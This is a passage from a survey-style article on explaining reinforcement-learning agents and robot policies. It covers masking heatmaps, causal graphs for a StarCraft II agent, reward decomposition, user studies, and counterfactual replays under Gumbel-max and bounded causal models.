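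The maps marked the coin as a good sign, which fits the idea that the agent was seeking the coin. Other researchers later moved the coin to random places in the level, and the same agent mostly ran past it to the far wall. During training the coin had always been at the end of the level, so no map of those levels could have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin or the wall. Telling the two goals apart required changing the game state, the kind of change that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

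### Erasing words from a route

Explanations are also hard to check for agents that follow written directions through a building, because these agents remember what they have read. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested six methods that score each word of the instruction by its importance to the next move. One way to check the scores is to erase the top-scoring words and see whether the agent chooses a different move. But if the instruction begins "Go to the living room" and "living" is erased at the second step, the agent may still remember the word from the first.

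Chen and colleagues therefore erase the words from the first step onward and force the agent along its original path until it reaches the step in question. The agent receives the same views as before, so any difference in its choice comes from the missing words. Blurring the ball in every frame of an identical game could have answered part of the Pong question in the same way.

Researchers often present attention weights as explanations. These are numbers inside the network that determine how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. For one of the two agents, in buildings it had not trained on, erasing the four words with the highest attention weights changed 28.7% of decisions, while erasing the four chosen by integrated gradients changed 48.1%. On a second dataset with longer instructions, the figures were 47.2% and 73.4%. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen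 words, so we can't tell how much better than chance the attention weights are.

The researchers also erased the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for each move. This changed 36.7% of decisions, compared with 49.1% for words chosen by integrated gradients on the same steps. The annotations were worse than the better heatmaps at identifying the words that affected the agent's decisions. The study covered only words and left heatmaps over the agent's views to future work. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), one of the papers that have since studied those heatmaps, scores them on whether the highlighted evidence supports the chosen move and whether it matches the objects in the instruction.

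### From game screens to robot arms

Zhang and colleagues, whose method the first section mentioned, brought the smudging approach to vision-language-action models. Their *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) lays a 7 × 7 grid over the camera pictures and blurs many cells at once. A random draw keeps each cell sharp with probability p = 0.3 and blurs the rest, so about 70% of the picture is out of focus at any time. The policy predicts an action from the clean picture and from each of N = 100 masked ones, and the score of a region is

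S = 1 / (N(1 − p)) · Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖ), with δₖ = ‖âₖ − a*‖²

Here a* is the action for the clean picture, âₖ is the action under mask k, and mₖ is 1 where the picture stays sharp under that mask and 0 where it is blurred. The score is roughly the average change in the action over the masks that blurred the region.

Blurring many cells together can reveal features that blurring a single spot would miss. If the arm can locate a cup from its rim or its handle, hiding either one alone may change nothing, so blurring a single spot would make both look unimportant. However, one map takes about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method suits later analysis rather than use on a running robot.

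The second measure, the *Nuisance Mass Ratio* (NMR), condenses the map to one number. The simulator labels every part of the picture as the robot itself, something relevant to the task (objects, and supports such as the table), or nuisance (walls, shadows, distracting objects). The ratio is the share of the most influential regions that fall in the nuisance part:

NMR@k = |Hₖ ∩ nuisance| / |Hₖ|

Hₖ is the set of regions that hold the top k% of the total score. The ratio should ideally be close to zero, and it rises if the arm relies on a patch of wall to decide where to move its gripper.

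Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on these and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of rollouts on the familiar tasks, 29% on new tasks with similar objects or movements, and 17% on new tasks with neither. Across all 41 tasks, the correlation between NMR@10 and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where its movements depended more on irrelevant parts of the picture.

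That is a strong correlation for a measure that ignores how a rollout ends, but it needs careful interpretation. The chart has 205 points, from 41 tasks under five random seeds, but many tasks had almost the same success rate under every seed, so the effective sample is closer to 41. The researchers also tried five values of k and highlight the one with the strongest result, though they say the others were only slightly weaker. More importantly, the comparison is between tasks. A task with a small, fiddly object may be difficult and leave more background in view, which would produce a correlation even if the background did no harm. The arm never put a ring on a square peg, although it had trained on that task, and the precision required seems as likely a reason as distraction.

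To compare ISS with other heatmaps, the team altered the nuisance parts of the pictures with noise, warping and patches, and checked whether the map changed most when the action changed most. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights, and 0.33 to 0.47 for a map based on the size of the network's activations. This test favors ISS because ISS is itself computed from changes in the action.

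### Does masking escape the objection?

In Atrey and colleagues' terms, blurring part of a camera picture is still a distortion. It changes the picture while the cup stays where it is on the table, and no working camera produces a picture in which only three random squares out of ten are sharp. Zhang and colleagues argue in their theory that replacing a region with average values keeps the input realistic, but in practice they blur pixels. The policy may respond differently to these blurred pictures than to a real change in the scene.

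The NMR is less open to the other half of the objection, that people read stories into heatmaps. It doesn't depend on any interpretation of what the arm has understood. The background is defined in the simulator and the success rates come from separate rollouts, so the claim linking the ratio to success could have turned out false. That is an improvement on most of the 46 claims about Atari agents. The obvious next experiment is to repaint the wall or move the lamp in the simulator and see whether success rates fall most on the tasks with the highest ratios.

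Words are easier than images to change in a meaningful way. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies ISS to navigation by blurring images and deleting words, and it can also replace a word with its opposite. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" gives an instruction the agent might really receive, so the altered input is still realistic.

ISS is also limited because it blurs recorded pictures without letting the policy act on them, so it captures only the effect on the next movement. Hiding the tray while the arm is still reaching for the cup may not change the reach, but the arm may then have trouble putting the cup down. *IMPACT-VLA* tests for such later effects by removing the information that a method ranks highest, restarting the policy from the same initial state and letting it run. Rankings based on whole rollouts identified what the task needed more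 reliably than rankings based on the immediate change in the action. They scored 0.810 when the researchers removed the top-ranked information and measured the loss of success. They scored 0.104 when the researchers kept only that information, so the policy seldom succeeded with it alone.

A heatmap can also fade at a critical moment. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) computes gradient-based maps for models that generate movements by flow matching, as π0.5 does. In LIBERO, the map for the wrist camera sharpens on the object as the arm approaches and stays there while the arm carries it, then becomes weak and diffuse as the arm places it in the basket. Perhaps the policy no longer depends on the camera at that point, or perhaps the information is spread across the image, which the basket now fills. The map can't distinguish between these explanations, but covering the camera for the last second of the rollout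 would help to do so.

*ActGaze* (2026) uses the results of such masking to train the policy, guiding it towards the regions that matter for its actions. This improved the policy's performance on precise tasks, which is some evidence that relying on the right parts of the picture helps an arm succeed, though the extra training may have helped in other ways.

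## Answering "why" and "why not" for a StarCraft II agent

In *StarCraft II*, players build a base and an army to destroy their opponent's. Someone watching an agent add another supply depot may want to know what the depot is for, and why the agent didn't build barracks instead. A heatmap can show which part of the screen affected the action, but not what the action was for. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answered such questions by tracing an action's effects through a causal graph to something that earns the agent reward.

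### A graph with an action on every arrow

Their *action influence model* is a diagram of the game. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of barracks, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that it affects. Each arrow is labelled with the action the agent must take for the effect to occur. The researchers simplified the game to four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers, attack) and nine quantities. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the quantities as the numbers of workers, depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's own units, and the enemy units and buildings it has destroyed.

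The researchers specified the arrows by hand, and a program learned the size of each effect while the agent trained. For example, when the agent trains soldiers, its number of units depends on its depots and barracks:

units = F(depots, barracks)

F can be as simple as a weighted sum. The program records the state before and after each action and uses the record to adjust only that action's equations.

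To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from the number of depots to the end of the graph. Depots let the agent have more units, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings, and this destruction earns reward. In a larger graph the whole chain could overwhelm the user, so the method keeps only its first and last links.

### "Why not build barracks?"

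A "why not" question requires a second chain. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks.

The method first traces the chain from barracks, which also runs through the number of units to the destroyed units and buildings. It then uses the equations to estimate the state in which barracks would have been the best choice, and gets the same state with three depots instead of one. The paper doesn't show this calculation. The explanation is about depots because only their number differs between the two states. The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

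That answer is sensible, but it omits the number three, which is the most useful part. A user could check whether the agent builds barracks once it has three depots, whereas almost any choice could be described as "more desirable".

### What viewers learned

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. All watched clips from a 22-minute game. One group received no explanations, and another received statements from an older method, of the form "this action is likely to increase that quantity". The other two groups asked "why" and "why not" questions and received answers based on the causal graph or on a more detailed version of it.

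Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always chose "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. The percentages below come from a second scoring, in which "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 68% |
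| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 63% |
| Older method | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

People who saw explanations from the simpler graph predicted significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the older method (p = 0.034), but people who saw the detailed graph's explanations did not. With the simpler graph, people got about five and a half of eight predictions right, compared with just over four. They also rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's, though they didn't report significantly better understanding. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case an explanation that raised trust would have been misleading.

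Participants may have learned more about StarCraft than about this agent. They rated their experience of the game at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and a beginner who learns that an army needs depots can better predict any sensible player. However, the scores did not correlate significantly with experience. A fifth group that studied only the rules of the game would have helped to test this possibility.

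### A graph of the game or of the agent?

Suppose a second agent built a depot every minute only out of habit. In the state described above, the method would give the same answer for both agents and credit both with the same purpose, because the arrows describe how the game responds to actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by Madumal's team, describes the graph as capturing causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. But people drew the arrows, and the agent is *model-free*, meaning it learned which actions to take without learning to predict how the game would respond, so its network may contain nothing that corresponds to the graph.

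Madumal and colleagues checked the equations against the agent's behaviour. Their program predicted the next action by choosing the one whose equation implied the largest change. It was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but at best 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the model can't handle properly. The high agreement in StarCraft II shows that the agent usually acts as if it followed the graph, but not what the network computes. The walker's result suggests that the method would need considerable changes to work for a robot arm.

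The researchers list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Later methods learn the arrows from data, but they can miss effects that the data doesn't reveal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) found no arrow from the number of workers to the money available later in StarCraft II, although workers collect the money. The agent had tried building more workers too rarely for its training data to reveal the effect. An explanation based on this graph would misdescribe the game, but the missing arrow can show a developer what the agent failed to explore.

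In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn arrows from recordings of MicroRTS, a smaller strategy game. Experts choose the quantities, here the number of units of each type. For every pair, a statistical model estimates how a rise in one count changes the other while the remaining counts stay the same, and the program draws an arrow if the effect is reliably different from zero. Zhang and colleagues object that in games with many units, action influence models produce arrows that a viewer could infer from watching the game, such as an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base. One of their own arrows, from barracks to a type of soldier that only barracks can produce, seems open to the same objection. They say that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour and do not recover its internal computations.

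### Dividing the reward into parts

*Reward decomposition*, which Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues presented as an explanation method in 2019, stays closer to the agent because it uses the numbers by which the agent chooses. For every available action a in state s, this kind of agent estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest total. If the designers divide the reward into named types before training, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type c:

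Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

If the arm carrying a cup past a kettle had learned in this way, with a reward for reaching the tray and penalties for energy use and collisions, its estimates for passing on the left and right might be as follows.

| Route | Goal | Energy | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +8 | −1 | −5 | 2 |
| Right | +6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Right minus left | −2 | −1 | +4 | +1 |

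The arm goes right because this scores 4 better on collisions and only 3 worse elsewhere. The totals alone, 3 and 2, don't show that collisions decided the choice. When there are many types of reward, the table becomes hard to read. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shorter form, the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it consists of the advantage on collisions.

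The agent chooses by adding up these parts, so they faithfully describe the final comparison. They don't show how the network arrived at −5 for a collision on the left, or whether that estimate is right. The method also needs a reward that someone can divide into meaningful parts, so it can't explain a robot policy trained purely by imitation.

### Reward bars and heatmaps for lay users

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people without AI training in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's estimates for six types of reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the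 end, they described how the agent worked.

Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars and maps seemed to help with different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, ten had seen saliency maps. The agent also often predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked an enemy, although it appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Eight people noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers call it, and all eight had seen reward bars.

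The error came from training, when the agent sometimes explored by acting at random and hit its own side. Its estimates still included these accidents after the random actions had stopped. A viewer could hardly have found this error by watching the agent play, which is a good reason to show people the numbers behind a choice.

More information helped people describe the agent, but it sometimes made a particular move harder to predict. Prediction accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group got better over time. At three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. One successful participant who had neither simply reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

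### When each consequence is due

Even a separate estimate for collisions doesn't show when a collision is likely. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues divide the value by time:

Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Oₕ(s, a)

Here Oₕ is the reward the agent can expect h steps after taking action a, if it then follows its policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same method can forecast events, with Oₕ as the probability that the event happens at that step. A program learns the expected total for the first step, the first two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next to get the individual Oₕ values. It can also learn from actions the policy would not choose, so the forecasts can answer "why not" questions.

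The researchers tried this on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one move in ten. With 10 units, the forecast shows a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it shows refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and no pickup before about step 18. Comparing the forecasts shows that the policy switches from driving directly to refuelling first when the fuel drops from 10 units to 9.

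In another state, the policy moves south, and a user might ask why it didn't move east. Going south leads to a quick pickup and drop-off but carries about a 50% chance of running out of fuel on the way, while going east takes the taxi to the petrol station first. South has the higher expected reward, but a taxi company might well reconsider its rewards after seeing those odds.

On average, the forecasts were within 2.5 percentage points of the exact probabilities for every event. The worst errors were much larger, from 12 to 28 points for actions the policy chose and from 20 to 78 points for the alternatives. An answer to "why not east?" could therefore occasionally be badly wrong, and the user would have no way of knowing. Someone also has to decide which events to forecast. The forecasts describe the policy's results but don't explain how the network produces them.

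Forecasts of this kind cover a series of steps, so they can help explain a route. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain a sequence of interactions, compared with 90 that explain an action and 176 that explain a whole policy, and suspects that this gap is due to the influence of research on classifiers.

### Recent tests on people

Ruggeri and colleagues did not test their forecasts on users, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman*, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of single moments in the game and guessed the agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

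| Explanation | Correct guesses | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die, because only its forecasts included negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance. People rated descriptions of the next action almost the same as videos but guessed correctly far less often with the descriptions, and those who felt very confident after reading them were right only 20.8% of the time. The test put saliency maps and action descriptions at a disadvantage, since one action may suit several goals. Some participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing. Even so, the ratings were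 a poor measure of how well people understood.

Videos can be even more useful when users choose what to watch. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), users specify how a clip should begin and end, and the system finds matching clips of the agent. Thirteen students looked for a fault that the researchers had planted in a simulated car, which tried to hit other cars once it had been in a certain lane and position. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. The groups are too small to establish a difference, but the students who used ASQ-IT searched for cases that could disprove their theories about the fault, and six of the eight revised them.

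In the MicroRTS study, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller asked eight experienced players to predict what would happen a few steps later. The players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal graph and four out of eight without it. The researchers call this result exploratory. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also counted correct predictions, in simulated search-and-rescue missions with several agents.

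Studies with robots often measure trust instead. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot damaged people's trust, then explained itself to only one of two groups of 19. Trust recovered to 7.89 in that group and 6.21 in the other (p = 0.026). This is useful to robot designers, but a false explanation might have worked just as well. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) used 14 questions about trust and seven about the quality of the explanations, including how well participants felt they understood the robot's navigation.

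Most explanation methods are never tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they will have missed studies described in other words. Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed far fewer papers, found user tests in about one in five. For reinforcement learning, Saulières counted 55 papers with a user study out of 238 (23%), so researchers who explain agents seem to test on people about as often as the rest of the field. But Suh and colleagues report that many of the studies they found asked participants little more than whether they thought the system was explainable.

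## Asking what would have happened under another action

The forecasts for the simulated taxi describe what usually follows an action. After a failure, a user may want to know what would have happened on that occasion under another action. For example, if a robot tried to lift a cup from the side and dropped it, the user may want to know whether a grasp from above would have worked.

Explanations of classifiers often answer a similar-sounding question. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan, the customer may ask what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) describes the usual method, which searches for a change to the customer's details, such as a lower credit card debt, that raises the predicted probability of repayment above the bank's threshold. The search requires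 only access to the model, since the model can be run again on the altered details.

We can run a robot policy on an altered camera image to find out which movement it would have chosen. But if the robot was trying to pick up a cup, whether it would have succeeded also depends on the cup, the table and the gripper. To work that out, we need a model of how the world responds to actions and an estimate of the chance conditions on that occasion, such as how wet the cup was.

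*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places questions about what would have happened under another action on the top rung of a ladder described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. The rungs are seeing (what tends to go with what), doing (what an action will bring about) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). A table in the paper lists nine approaches to explaining robots, with six at doing and three at imagining.

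### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A *structural causal model* of a decision process separates the rules of the world from its luck:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

Sₜ is the state, Aₜ the action, and Uₜ the *noise*, which stands for everything else that affects the step. Once the noise is fixed, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. An ordinary Markov decision process gives only the probability of each next state, so we can't use it to determine which one would have followed on a particular occasion.

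Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. *Abduction* infers which noise values are compatible with what happened. *Action* replaces the recorded action with the alternative. *Prediction* runs the rule f again with the inferred noise. A replay of a long episode does this at every step, so it matches the record until the first changed action and may diverge after that.

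Suppose a robot's side grasp succeeds 60% of the time and its top grasp 70%, and a side grasp has just failed. The chance that a top grasp would have succeeded instead may differ from 70%, because the failure may be evidence about the cup. The table shows three ways the outcomes of the two grasps could be related, and what would happen in each case on 100 occasions.

| How chance connects the grasps | Both work | Only side works | Only top works | Neither works | Would the top grasp have worked? |
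|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Independent luck | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| Opposite luck | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 of 40, or 100% |

If side grasps mostly fail because the cup is wet, a top grasp would probably have failed too, but if they fail because the cup is lying in a position that suits a grasp from above, the top grasp would have worked. In every row, the side grasp works 60 times and the top grasp 70 times. Running more trials of the same kind wouldn't show which row is right, because the cup has moved by the time the robot tries the second grasp, so it can't make both attempts on the same occasion.

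Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general limits. Provided that nothing hidden affects both the choice of grasp and its success, and that the top grasp is at least as good as the side grasp, they are

(p_top − p_side) / (1 − p_side) ≤ answer ≤ min(p_top, 1 − p_side) / (1 − p_side)

With 0.7 and 0.6, the lower limit is 0.1/0.4 = 25% and the upper limit is 0.4/0.4 = 100%. These limits are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without a further assumption.

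Better measurements can help, though. Suppose a sensor shows that the cup is wet on 30 of the 100 occasions, and suppose both grasps always fail on a wet cup and the top grasp always works on a dry one. Then the "same luck" row is the right one. The cup's wetness, which had counted as noise, is now part of the state, so the sensor reading from the failed attempt settles whether the top grasp would have worked.

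### The Gumbel-max assumption

Researchers who want a single answer have to assume how chance works. A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced for this purpose. It gives each possible outcome j a score, and the outcome with the highest score happens:

next state = the j with the largest log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ

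The gⱼ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose shape ensures that each outcome is selected with the right probability. A replay uses random numbers compatible with the record and changes only the probabilities.

Both grasps use the same two random numbers, one for success and one for failure. The side grasp fails when the failure number exceeds the success number by more than log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. The top grasp fails when the gap is more than log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. So the top grasp would also have failed in three quarters of the cases in which the side grasp fails. The Gumbel-max method therefore gives a 25% chance that the top grasp would have succeeded when the side grasp fails, the lowest that the data allow.

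Oberst and Sontag chose the model for a property they call *counterfactual stability*. A different outcome can replace the one that occurred only if the new action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the original outcome. When the only outcomes are success and failure, an action with a higher chance of success therefore never turns a success into a failure, as in the "same luck" row of the table. This assumption is reasonable for wet cups but not for cups whose position favours one grasp over the other.

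With more outcomes, two causal models can give completely different answers. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes in which both models give the same probabilities. After the same observation, the alternative action is certain to lead to outcome 3 in one model and to outcome 4 in the other. Stability excludes outcome 3 here, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can show whether the Gumbel-max model is correct.

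### A sepsis policy that looked better than it was

Oberst and Sontag wanted to help doctors inspect a treatment policy before anyone used it on patients. They tested their approach on a simple simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and the policy can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, which gives a reward of 1. A patient dies when at least three signs are abnormal at once, which gives a reward of −1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

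In place of doctors, a near-optimal policy with full information treated 1,000 patients, taking a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers then removed glucose and diabetes from the records and estimated the probability of each next state from the remaining data. They used this model to compute a new policy. They also repeated the experiment with glucose and diabetes left in, and ran each version 100 times.

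| Average reward | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, estimated by reweighting the records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, estimated by the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, when actually used in the simulator | −0.27 | −0.19 |

(Reweighting gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen.)

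Both estimates made the new policy look better than the recorded treatment, although it was much worse. Counterfactual replays were about as optimistic on average as the learned model, as expected, because replays averaged over many episodes should reproduce that model's ordinary predictions. In the grasp table, the top grasp works 70 times in every row, and the rows differ only in when it works. The Gumbel-max assumption likewise affects which patients would have gone home under the new policy, but not how many.

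The replays were more useful for individual patients, because a doctor can check a claim about one patient against that patient's file. Oberst and Sontag replayed each recorded history five times under the new policy and compared the most common outcome with the real one. About 10% of the patients had died in the record but went home in most of their replays.

For one such patient, all five replays match the record until step 2, where the treatments diverge, and all end in discharge. But the patient's file also records glucose, which was dangerously low at several steps where the new policy would have stopped treatment. The learned model did not include glucose, and dangerous levels were fairly rare, so it gave patients a high probability of discharge if their other three signs were normal and treatment stopped.

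The replays were probably wrong about this patient, who could not have gone home with abnormal glucose. They still revealed a flaw in the policy, which the researchers had computed from the same learned model. The policy stopped treatment because the model wrongly predicted a discharge. The replays are therefore a more faithful explanation of the policy than the "why not" answers are of the StarCraft agent, since those answers came from a causal graph drawn by people.

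No doctor took part in the test, however, and the researchers had planted the flaw, so they knew where to look. A reviewer could find it only because glucose was in the patient's file. Even with nothing hidden, the new policy still scored −0.19, and the learned model still overestimated its score by a wide margin. Oberst and Sontag suggest that 1,000 patients may have been too few to learn good probabilities for 1,440 states, but say that their experiment can't separate the causes.

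### The best history with a few changes

A replay under a different policy may change almost every action, which makes it hard to learn from. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. A doctor could then learn, for example, which three decisions mattered most.

Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. At each step there are two options:

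keep = R(s, a*) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a*) · h(s′, r − 1, c)

change = max over a ≠ a* of [ R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) ]

Here a* is the recorded action, the sums run over the possible next states s′, and P̃ is the counterfactual probability from the Gumbel-max model. The value h(s, r, c) is the larger of the two, except that once c reaches 0, the only option is to keep the recorded action. The result is a rule that gives an action for each state the replay might reach, because the best second change can depend on the outcome of the first.

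Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this method to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, each over 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session, from a list of 11. With up to three changes of theme, the improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. They take this as a sign that most therapists' choices were close to optimal. It could also mean that five levels of severity are too coarse to show what a better choice would have achieved.

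For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The alternatives mostly replaced sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's thoughts, with behavioural activation, which works on daily activities. The changes clustered around sessions 10, 13 and 16. The patient had recovered earlier but began to get worse around session 10. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found the suggestion sensible, because restructuring is hard to apply when symptoms are severe.

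Her approval makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the patient would have done better. Therapists also see much more than a severity score, and if they tended to choose behavioural activation for people who were about to improve anyway, the records would make that theme look more effective than it is. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the results' usefulness depends crucially on the causal model they assumed.

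### Bounds instead of a single answer

One way to handle this problem is to report the whole range of answers that the data allow. This range is difficult to compute directly for a decision process with many states, because each value of the noise has to specify where every action would lead from every state. Two grasps with two outcomes each give four possibilities, shown in the middle columns of the grasp table, but a process with ten states and two actions gives 10²⁰.

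Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found formulas that give the exact bounds without this search. Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful, and they widen as a replay goes on. The researchers therefore assume stability for the outcome that occurred. They also require that an outcome that occurred does not become less likely in the replay than it would ordinarily be, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't does not become more likely.

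Lally and colleagues added the conditions because the Gumbel-max model can violate them. In a small example, the recorded action could have led to a certain state but didn't. Under the alternative action, that state ordinarily has a 60% probability, but the Gumbel-max model raises it to 65%. Lally and colleagues find it odd that failing to reach a state under one action should make it more likely under another, and their conditions fix the probability at 60%.

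For the failed side grasp, their formulas give a range of 25% to 70%. This includes the answers from Gumbel-max and independent luck but not the one from opposite luck. The range doesn't shrink to 25% because the formulas apply stability only to the recorded failure, which leaves open whether a successful side grasp could have been a failed top grasp. A range is less satisfying to a user than a single number, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between causal models.

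The choice of causal model matters more when outcomes are more random. The upper and lower bounds on a counterfactual probability were 0.08 apart on average in a grid world with little randomness, and 0.55 apart in a more random version. Explaining what would have happened under another action may therefore require few causal assumptions for a reliable robot in a controlled factory, but in a crowded kitchen the answer could vary widely depending on the assumptions.

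Lally and colleagues also use the bounds to find alternative actions that still do well in the worst case. In their sepsis simulation, which uses a different reward scale, the average worst-case reward was 1,660 for their method and −85 for the Gumbel-max method. Their method also did better in the other four tests. This comparison favours their method because it was designed for the worst case. For one sepsis patient with a catastrophic outcome, the Gumbel-max alternative did better on average, though neither method's alternative reliably improved on what had happened.

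*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by using incomplete knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some of the ways chance might connect the outcomes.

All these bounds assume that we know the ordinary probabilities exactly, but they are usually estimated from data. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) give each probability a margin of error and look for the fewest changed actions that guarantee a chosen expected reward despite this uncertainty. In one grid-world episode, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action kept it out of the fire in most replays, but it never reached the goal. Changing two actions got it to the goal in over 60% of replays. The explanation of what went wrong therefore depends on whether the user wanted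 the agent to avoid the fire or to reach the goal.

The Gumbel-max method often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so a user who followed its explanation might correct one mistake and still fail. The robust method sometimes includes more changes than necessary, especially when data are scarce. It also requires a limited list of fully observed states and doesn't yet handle continuous movements, so it can't yet be applied directly to a robot arm that uses a camera to locate a cup.

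### Rewinding a robot's attempt

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by rerunning the episode in a simulator with a different action, reusing the saved random numbers that produced the noise. But the programmer has already chosen, perhaps without noticing, how the outcomes of different actions are related. For example, a program might draw one random number between 0 and 1 and count a side grasp as a success if the number is below 0.6, and a top grasp if it is below 0.7. A top grasp would then have succeeded in 25% of the cases where the side grasp failed. If the program draws a separate number for each type of grasp, the figure is 70%.

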